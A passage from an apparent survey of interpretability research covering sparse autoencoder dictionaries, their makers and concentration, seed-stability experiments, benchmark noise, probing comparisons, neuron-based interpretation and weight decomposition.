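Open weights remove that barrier, but dictionaries for the largest open models are still rare. In 2025, Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It trained one on a custom set of reasoning problems and the other on mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* described them as the first public SAEs for any model of that scale. Most independent researchers can't easily run R1, so the company also published a database of the text that activates each latent most strongly. Researchers can look up what a latent responds to, but they still need to run the model to test what the latent does.

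Goodfire later trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company modified software for serving large models to save activations as it ran. Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from one layer, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Ten servers with eight GPUs each could collect them in about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. This is little compute by the standards of a large suite, and the engineering was the difficult part. The post shows examples of the latents and of steering with them, but it does not announce a public release of the SAE.

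Fewer dictionaries cover the open models of 2026. Kimi K2.5, released in January, also has a trillion parameters, and Raschka writes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that it set a new performance ceiling for open-weight models. In October 2026, Neuronpedia, the main website for browsing dictionaries, had none for Kimi K2.5 or any other model above 70 billion parameters. One user has shared a set of Jacobian lenses, titled *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, for the model of that name, which has about 280 billion parameters. These lenses use gradients to relate an activation to the model's second-to-last layer, and the user fitted them on only 25 prompts. They take much less compute to make than a dictionary, but they don't provide a list of latents.

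The premise therefore also holds for very large open models, at least for now. Hardly anyone has published a dictionary for these models, even though anyone is allowed to train one.

### How researchers get their dictionaries

Most released dictionaries are files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two projects make them much easier to use. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse latents, see which text activates them and amplify them to change a model's output. Decode Research's *SAELens* is a free code library for training SAEs and loading existing ones.

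The examples in a library's instructions are likely to influence what beginners use. An older version of the SAELens instructions showed users how to load an SAE that Joseph Bloom, one of the library's authors, made for GPT-2 small. The current version uses a 16,000-latent SAE from Gemma Scope, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Users can change a line or two of code to load any other SAE in the library's catalogue, or any SAELens-trained SAE on Hugging Face. David Chanin, another of the library's authors, made his own SAEs for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 available this way in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*.

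Google also steers users towards a small part of its own suite. *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the instructions for one of Google's chat models, recommends SAEs from four of the layers for most purposes, with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and between 30 and 60 active at once, and gives code for loading them with SAELens. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives similar advice and adds that the training course ARENA would switch to the new suite. In practice, only a handful of the thousands of dictionaries may therefore become reference dictionaries.

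Neuronpedia displays some suites more fully than others. Its list of models includes all ten Gemma 3 models in Gemma Scope 2. But when Lin and Chanin announced the addition of *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026, they had added only three of its 272 layers, one from each of three models. Researchers can download the rest from Hugging Face, but they have to compute examples and explanations of the latents themselves.

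Software can also lag behind models. The maker of *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* supplied separate code because, they wrote, neither SAELens nor TransformerLens, a popular library for reading activations, yet supported Qwen3.5's unusual architecture. Decode Research now describes SAELens dictionaries as compatible with any model written in PyTorch, the most common framework. Decode Research distributes dictionaries and has also trained its own, including the one on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-4B* page.

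Hosted tools can also disappear, a risk that researchers who rely on downloaded weights don't face. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a website for exploring Llama 3 8B, but by February 2026 the company had retired its SAE demonstration and programming interface.

It is hard to tell how often researchers use a released suite and how often they train their own. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to study how training changes a model. In *REINS SAE* (2026), Ding, Xu and colleagues released their own SAE checkpoints, which they used to make a model refuse certain requests. A reliable estimate would require checking the methods sections of a representative sample of papers.

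Download figures are a poor measure of how much a dictionary is used. Hugging Face did not track downloads for the independent Qwen3.8 suite or the REINS checkpoints. It showed 9 downloads in a month for Kroonen AI's SAE and 8 for EleutherAI's pair of layers, but these figures come from different dates. One download can also serve a whole laboratory, and people who only browse Neuronpedia don't download anything.

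### Measuring the concentration

Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. It equals 1 if one supplier has the whole market and 1/n if n suppliers have equal shares.

In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 35 releases, of which 25 were clearly SAEs or transcoders. Chanin had made five of them. Google, OpenMOSS, Karvonen, Bloom and another independent researcher, Andy Arditi, had two each, counting one that Karvonen made with a colleague. If the two anonymous releases had different makers, ten others had one each:

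index = (5² + 5 × 2² + 10 × 1²) / 25² = 55 / 625 ≈ 0.09

This is about what it would be if 11 makers had equal shares. Companies had made only five of the 25 releases: two from Google and one each from Alibaba, Goodfire and OpenAI.

Production looks far more concentrated if we count latents instead of releases. Google made about 450 million of the roughly 500 million latents in the four large suites, which puts the index at about 0.8, close to its value if one organization had made them all. Many of Google's latents must be near-duplicates, since it made the dictionaries for its chat models by continuing to train those for the base models. But leaving out the chat versions only lowers Google's share from about 90% to 84%.

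The number of releases is the better guide for someone who wants to study one layer of a small model, because they have many makers to choose from. For Llama 3.1 8B, OpenMOSS, EleutherAI and Goodfire have all published SAEs. A researcher could check whether a finding holds in all three, although they cover different layers and some are for different versions of the model. Someone who wants to use transcoders to trace a computation through every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model depends much more on Google. The number of latents reflects this dependence but exaggerates it, because a dictionary with a million latents isn't necessarily 60 times as useful as one with 16,000.

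Neither index includes releases that Neuronpedia doesn't host, such as the Qwen3.8 suite and the SAEs for DeepSeek R1. The indexes also don't measure use. If nine out of ten papers relied on the same SAE from Gemma Scope, the first index would still be 0.09.

The models studied also come mostly from a few developers. Of the 40 models on Neuronpedia's list, Google developed 18 and Alibaba 12. Some are listed for tools other than dictionaries, but the pattern suggests that a developer can attract interpretability research by releasing good small models, no matter who trains the dictionaries.

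Neuronpedia developed around SAEs but has become less tied to dictionaries as it has added other ways of describing a network. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site added more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models in June 2026 and 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models in November.

### Many makers, few recipes

Independent makers can train dictionaries in much the same way. The Qwen Team used TopK SAEs with an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that helps revive latents that have stopped activating. It took this term from OpenAI's 2024 work and gave it a weight of 1/32. The user who trained the Qwen3.8 suite also used TopK with an auxiliary loss of the same weight. EleutherAI used MultiTopK, another design from OpenAI, which lets people change the number of active latents after training.

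Anthropic's methods have spread too. Goodfire based the setup of its Llama SAEs on Anthropic's April 2024 update, and Lieberum and colleagues took parts of their training procedure from Anthropic's papers. OpenAI and Anthropic have thus influenced public dictionaries for other companies' models far more than their own releases would suggest.

Some makers use different designs. Google uses JumpReLU in both Gemma Scope suites, and it built Gemma Scope 2 with a version of the Matryoshka method, which trains the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own. Chanin's SAEs also use the Matryoshka method. These designs differ in how they choose and order active latents, but they all rely on the assumption that an activation can be rebuilt as a sparse sum of directions, so any flaw in it could affect them all.

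## Experiments on whether findings depend on the dictionary used

Relying on one maker's dictionary matters only if another dictionary would lead to different findings. The most direct test is to train several dictionaries on the same model and compare them. In the fairly small models tested so far, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights often share 30% to 75% of their latents. The shared latents account for most of the reconstruction, though, and dictionaries with different latents can score almost equally well on practical tasks. A claim about one latent is therefore much more likely to depend on the dictionary than a claim about the dictionary's overall performance.

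### Matching latents between two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so researchers have to match the latents of two SAEs before they can count how many the SAEs share. They usually compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

Suppose each of two dictionaries has three latents:

- Dictionary A: a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1)
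- Dictionary B: b₁ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), b₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), b₃ = (0, 1, 0)

We start by computing all nine similarities. For a₂ and b₁, the result is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.94.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Next, we match each latent in A to one in B and count the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7, a common threshold. If we match each latent to its nearest counterpart, a₁ and a₂ both match b₁, a₃ matches b₂, and all three pairs meet the threshold. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. This matches a₂ to b₃, with a similarity of only 0.60, so the shared fraction falls to two thirds.

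The choice of matching method makes little difference in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, matched each latent to its nearest counterpart. When they tried one-to-one pairing instead, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm and required both the encoder and decoder directions to match. A similarity threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, which is still far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the one nearest to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

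### Retraining from a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP of Pythia 160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed that set the starting weights. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30% of their latents.

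Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would activate. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher with only the other SAE could easily have missed the citation latent.

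Earlier work had suggested SAEs were more stable than this. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported, based on two seeds, that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies that found high overlap used narrower dictionaries and the L1 penalty. Their own L1 SAEs also agreed more across seeds than their TopK ones.

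Gerasimov and colleagues ran a much larger test, training 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is well above 42%, but the experiments differ in model, site, width and matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE designs. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

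| SAE design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

So the design that reconstructs activations best at this sparsity is also the least reproducible. More training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share of TopK latents levelled off at about 8%.

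Unstable latents matter less than stable ones, at least individually. They activate less than half as often, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings more often (39% versus 11% for stable latents).

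As a group, however, the unstable latents occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The SAEs recovered the plane each time but divided it up differently. The experiment shows that features confined to a plane can produce unstable latents, but not that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

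Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them it had initialised every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite with the same seed. Comparisons between SAEs in that suite may therefore overstate how well independent dictionaries would agree. If many studies use the same SAE, they share its seed-dependent latents, so agreement among the studies doesn't show that those latents would reappear in an SAE trained with a different seed. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 partly address this problem.

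### Training for agreement between seeds

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace part of the instability to the encoder. It produces each description in one step, and the result is often worse than the best sparse description the dictionary allows. Training then adjusts the dictionary to fit these poor descriptions.

The ConSDL method drops the encoder. For each activation, it searches for the sparse combination of directions that best balances reconstruction error against an L1 penalty. Because the penalty shrinks the active entries, ConSDL then recalculates their sizes without it and updates the dictionary. An extra term discourages nearly parallel directions from being active together.

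Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on two vision models and two small language models, with three seeds for each setting. Directions matched across seeds had an average similarity of 0.84, 17.6% above the average for six SAE designs but only 1.9% above the best of them. The gain over the best SAE design was larger for the activations of matched latents, whose correlation across seeds was 0.78, or 13.3% higher. ConSDL also takes more compute to train.

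Different methods can produce different dictionaries even when each method gives consistent results across seeds. In the vision model CLIP, one latent of an L1 SAE responded broadly to beer bottles and related objects, while ConSDL had five similar directions for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Agreement between seeds also doesn't prove that a dictionary is right, since every seed could produce the same red-triangle latent. In artificial data, though, methods whose runs agreed more also tended to recover more of the true features.

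### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier hope among researchers that a wide enough SAE would find a model's canonical units, a set of parts that is unique, complete and impossible to split further. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

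The first experiment moved latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the narrow SAE lacked, and if it got worse, the latent duplicated something already there. Similarity predicted the outcome fairly well, since latents with no counterpart above 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. The results show that narrow dictionaries are incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no such counterpart in the SAE half its width. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the narrow SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse wherever it was active.

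Leask and colleagues then asked whether the latents of a wide SAE could be split further. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of the first, so that it rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To check that such pieces made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's pieces and asked which of five latents they came from. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

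The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the wide latents' directions, but its own latents closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar width. This is better evidence than Till had for the suspicion that widening a dictionary adds combinations. The novel latents show that it also adds new information. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task.

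Even rescaling the activations can change what an SAE learns. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) built artificial data from known features and stretched some dimensions up to 100 times more than others. SAEs trained in the coordinates where the features were created recovered directions with an average similarity of 0.84 to the true ones, compared with about 0.5 for SAEs trained on the other version of the data. Both versions contain the same information, and for a real model nobody knows which coordinates are right.

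### Transcoders compared with SAEs

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares transcoders and SAEs trained on the same MLPs with the same data. It also introduces the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from the MLP's input to its output, so the latents only have to account for what that path misses. A language model wrote descriptions of about 500 latents of each kind. The researchers measured how accurately the descriptions identified text that activates the latent, and how much the original model's prediction loss rose when the dictionary's output replaced the MLP's.

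| Model | Description accuracy: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Rise in loss: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | not tested | 79.4% | 1.50% | not tested | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | not tested | 79.6% | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders had the clearest latents and disrupted the model least in every model tested. Plain transcoders had clearer latents than SAEs on Pythia but disrupted the model slightly more. Transcoders and SAEs did about equally well at probing, and both showed absorption, in which a specific latent activates in some cases where a general one should. Paulo and colleagues recommend that researchers who study MLPs switch to transcoders. They compared scores and not findings, so their experiment doesn't show whether switching would change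 researchers' conclusions about a model.

### Trained SAEs against random baselines

High scores are convincing only if a bad dictionary would score lower. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, in 100 dimensions. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

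They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at random values. One baseline had a random decoder that never changed, and another had a random encoder. In a third, training could adjust each decoder direction but had to keep its similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on three common tests:

- **Quality of automatic descriptions:** 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs
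- **Probing with single latents:** 0.69 and 0.72
- **Editing one fact about a subject without changing others:** 0.73 and 0.72

The results are less damaging to SAEs than this list suggests. The third baseline is only partly random, because a similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE and about 60% for the two fully frozen baselines. The editing score also fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 with a frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

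Recurrence across seeds may be a more demanding test than automatic description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well.

### Whether the benchmarks can tell dictionaries apart

Chanin ran the standard benchmark suite, SAEBench, five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the benchmark's random seed, so any difference in score was noise. From these differences, Chanin calculated how far apart two scores from single runs must be for the gap to be more than noise.

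| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

If the random-baseline experiments are similarly noisy, a gap of 0.03 in single-latent probing is too small to interpret from one run. A gap of the same size in description quality is probably real, which would mean trained SAEs are slightly better.

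The last two measures both involve deleting latents. Spurious correlation removal measures how much of the bias in a deliberately biased classifier disappears when researchers delete the latents linked to that bias. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as SAE training went on, which would make an untrained SAE better than a trained one. This is a worse problem than noise, and Chanin advises against using either measure to judge SAEs.

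The remaining measures broadly agreed when the SAEs were very different, but for variants of one design, the average correlation between the measures' rankings was only 0.08. A maker could therefore defend almost any variant by choosing a benchmark that favored it. Of the measures Chanin tested, probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable.

### SAEs against simple probes

Researchers who can already name a concept can look for it with a probe, which takes much less compute than training a dictionary. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ordinary linear probes with probes that could use only a few SAE latents. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, which included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety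 training) that were not in the training data. Some test requests looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, a probe did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than those trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably lost useful information.

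Smith and colleagues also tested whether a different dictionary would change the result. The original SAEs had not been trained on the chat model's own replies, so the team used chat data to train new ones from scratch and to continue training the old ones. The two approaches worked about equally well, and each closed only about half the gap with the linear probes. SAEs did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes. The results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

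*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a broader set of probing tasks, including some with scarce or mislabelled data. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, added that an SAE's reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

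Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect decomposition might not produce better probes in DeepMind's test, because the experiment also assumes that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of them. A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that such a large gap implied they had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection seems right on the question of whether SAE latents are real parts of the model, but it doesn't show that SAEs are useful for this task.

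### Latents that seem to represent reasoning

Changing dictionaries won't expose a mistake that comes from how researchers interpret latents. Several studies had identified "reasoning features" by looking for latents that activate more on step-by-step solutions than on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such latents respond to reasoning or only to the words that usually accompany it.

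For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the experiment tested the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. Inserting a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent into passages with no reasoning made between 45% and 90% of the latents significantly more active, although this range includes some small effects.

For each of the remaining latents, another language model guessed what the latent detected and tried to prove the reasoning label wrong. It wrote passages that contained no reasoning but still activated the latent, and it paraphrased real reasoning so that the latent did not activate. None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down".

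The dictionaries included Gemma Scope 2 and an SAE that a separate group had trained on reasoning text for a model derived from DeepSeek R1. Both had the same problem, so using a dictionary from a second maker would not have helped. A possible reason, based on a mathematical analysis by Ma and colleagues, is that a sparsity penalty favours one stable cue over behaviour that varies in many dimensions. Their tests don't rule out reasoning that is spread over many latents, or latents that mix reasoning with a verbal cue.

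### When different dictionaries are equally useful

One reply to the seed experiments is that a dictionary doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose themselves recommend treating an SAE's latents as a practical way to divide up the activations, not as a universal list of features. Marks was also content to regard SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering.

Choi and colleagues provide good evidence for this reply. They probed GPT-2 small on the 113 tasks, using five latents at a time. Five of the six SAE designs scored 0.79 or 0.80 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, the sixth scored 0.75, and ConSDL scored 0.79. For every method, the variation between seeds was too small to show at two decimal places. Dictionaries whose latents differed considerably between runs were therefore equally good for probing.

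The reply works for tasks that depend only on performance, such as classifying text. It is weaker when the finding is about a particular latent. If a researcher reports that a model has a feature for Supreme Court citations, or none for deception, training the dictionary with another seed might reverse the result. Two probes with equal accuracy can also use different latents and so give different explanations.

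Checking whether a finding depends on the dictionary costs little for an open model. In the earlier example of a 27-billion-parameter model, training ten SAEs at one layer on the same billion tokens would take about 75 H100-hours, or roughly $220, because the model only has to run once for all ten. This would show whether a latent reappears with a different seed, but not whether it reappears with a different method.

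### What these experiments leave open about frontier models

The seed experiments used models with about 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the reasoning study had 12 billion, so we can't assume their results hold for frontier models. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared fewer latents than two for Pythia 160M, but the Llama SAEs were also four times as wide, and width alone lowers the overlap. Longer training raises it. Developers of frontier models can train wider dictionaries for longer, so we don't know whether the overlap would be higher or lower. Choi and colleagues also leave open whether ConSDL's advantage would hold in models with billions of parameters.

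The probing results may not apply to tasks with few labelled examples. Linear probes need these examples, which are easy to collect for harmful requests but much harder to collect for a model's hidden goals. A dictionary might be most useful when labels are scarce, but measuring accuracy also takes labels, so accuracy tests can provide little evidence of whether the dictionary works in those cases.

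The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic, could train a second dictionary from a new random seed and publish the share of latents that reappear in it, without releasing either dictionary or the model's weights.

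## Rival decompositions, their costs and their makers

To find a flaw that all SAEs share, researchers need a method that divides the network on a different principle, because another SAE trained from a different seed would have the same flaw. They can study the network's own neurons, split its weights, or train a new model whose weights are mostly zero. Anthropic has also developed two ways of reading an activation's content without dividing the network. Some of these methods need little computing, but Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic lead most of the work, and none of the methods gives outsiders access to a closed model's internals.

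### Studying neurons directly

A researcher who studies neurons doesn't have to train a dictionary, because the parts are the coordinates inside each MLP. The approach fell out of favour when so many neurons looked polysemantic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

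Cammarata now works at Goodfire. The essay, published in October 2026, gives a very different estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Neurons in current models can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, and a pole is one end of that range. In preliminary audits, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These percentages depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts and what they regard as one job.

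Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token. They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert-layer neuron activations to zero on each run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

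They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct functions. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Looking at later neurons helps because a neuron's role may lie in what it predicts. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also seemed to have unrelated functions but was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

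Finally, research agents (language models that plan and run experiments) wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these estimates in place of the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
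- **Writing:** A model used the description to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the weakest evidence of the three. Random passages rarely relate to a neuron's topic, so even a vague description would score well. Simulation is a harder test, because the estimates have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

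Work outside Goodfire also supports using neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as SAE latents do. They used this result to build a complete procedure for tracing circuits through neurons.

The computing cost is low. Running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 10 billion tokens takes about 43 H100-hours, or $130, by the same counting rule as for dictionaries. The agents probably cost much more. Describing all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would cost about $46,000 at an assumed ten cents each. Dictionaries also need descriptions, and these often cost more, since a single Llama Scope SAE has at least 32,000 latents while each layer of that model has 14,336 neurons.

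Neurons cover only the MLPs, however. The residual stream has none, and attention needs some other treatment.

### The dispute over superposition

If neurons are as clear as Goodfire's results suggest, the main argument for training dictionaries weakens. Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, much of which came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit there in which a car feature seemed to spread across several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network stored the car as a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

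Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense, which had been another puzzle. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a neuron for each kind. If superposition were the right explanation, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons instead.

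Cammarata attributes much of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up neighbouring concepts during training. One neuron that detected the sequence "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", in which those two letters never appear side by side. The neuron looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the end result.

stefanhex, in *stefanhex's shortform*, welcomed the essay as a valuable contribution but worried that people were overestimating how much the field understands. A reader who commented there questioned the distinction between clean and mixed neurons. InceptionV1 has a famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If it turns out to detect a V shape, we call it clean only because people already have a word for that shape. The comment is a fair warning about percentages like Cammarata's 90%, though it matters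 less for tests such as simulation, which depend on prediction and don't require anyone to count concepts.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, each feature has its own direction, at right angles to the others, but these directions don't line up with the neurons.

A model can also have superposition in its residual stream when each of its neurons stands for a single concept. A four-layer model that Goodfire has studied has 12,288 MLP neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at most 768 of them can write in directions at right angles to one another. If every neuron stood for a different concept, the stream would have to hold far more concepts than it has dimensions, which is superposition as researchers usually define it. Finding such neurons therefore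 wouldn't show that SAEs for the residual stream are unnecessary.

In a separate post, stefanhex argued that most memorisation in language models probably relies on superposition. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to detect the combination of "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport". A large model stores so many such facts that it probably can't have a separate neuron for each combination, so it has to compute them with overlapping sets of neurons. The question is still open, and one useful test would be to remove the weak activations, as Tigges and colleagues did, and measure recall of rare facts rather than average loss, which a single fact barely affects.

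### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, which stay the same for every input, instead of its activations. The most developed version is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

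Each term, called a subcomponent, takes the amount of one direction v in the input and adds that much of another direction u to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

A helper network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. VPD trains the subcomponents and the helper together, with four aims:

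- The subcomponents should add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible should be important for any one token.
- The model's output should stay nearly the same when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed or weakened.
- Each should be simple, so there is an extra penalty on those that are important very often, which tend to combine several jobs.

The third aim makes the method strict. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once could miss them. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so VPD has to count both as important. There are too many combinations to check them all, so VPD uses an adversarial search to find the ones that do the most damage. Without this test, a decomposition could store a separate set of weights for each training example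 and reveal nothing about how the network works.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, with an average of 205 active per token. Many were easy to interpret, including some that work across several attention heads. They also changed the model's emoticon predictions by manually editing one subcomponent.

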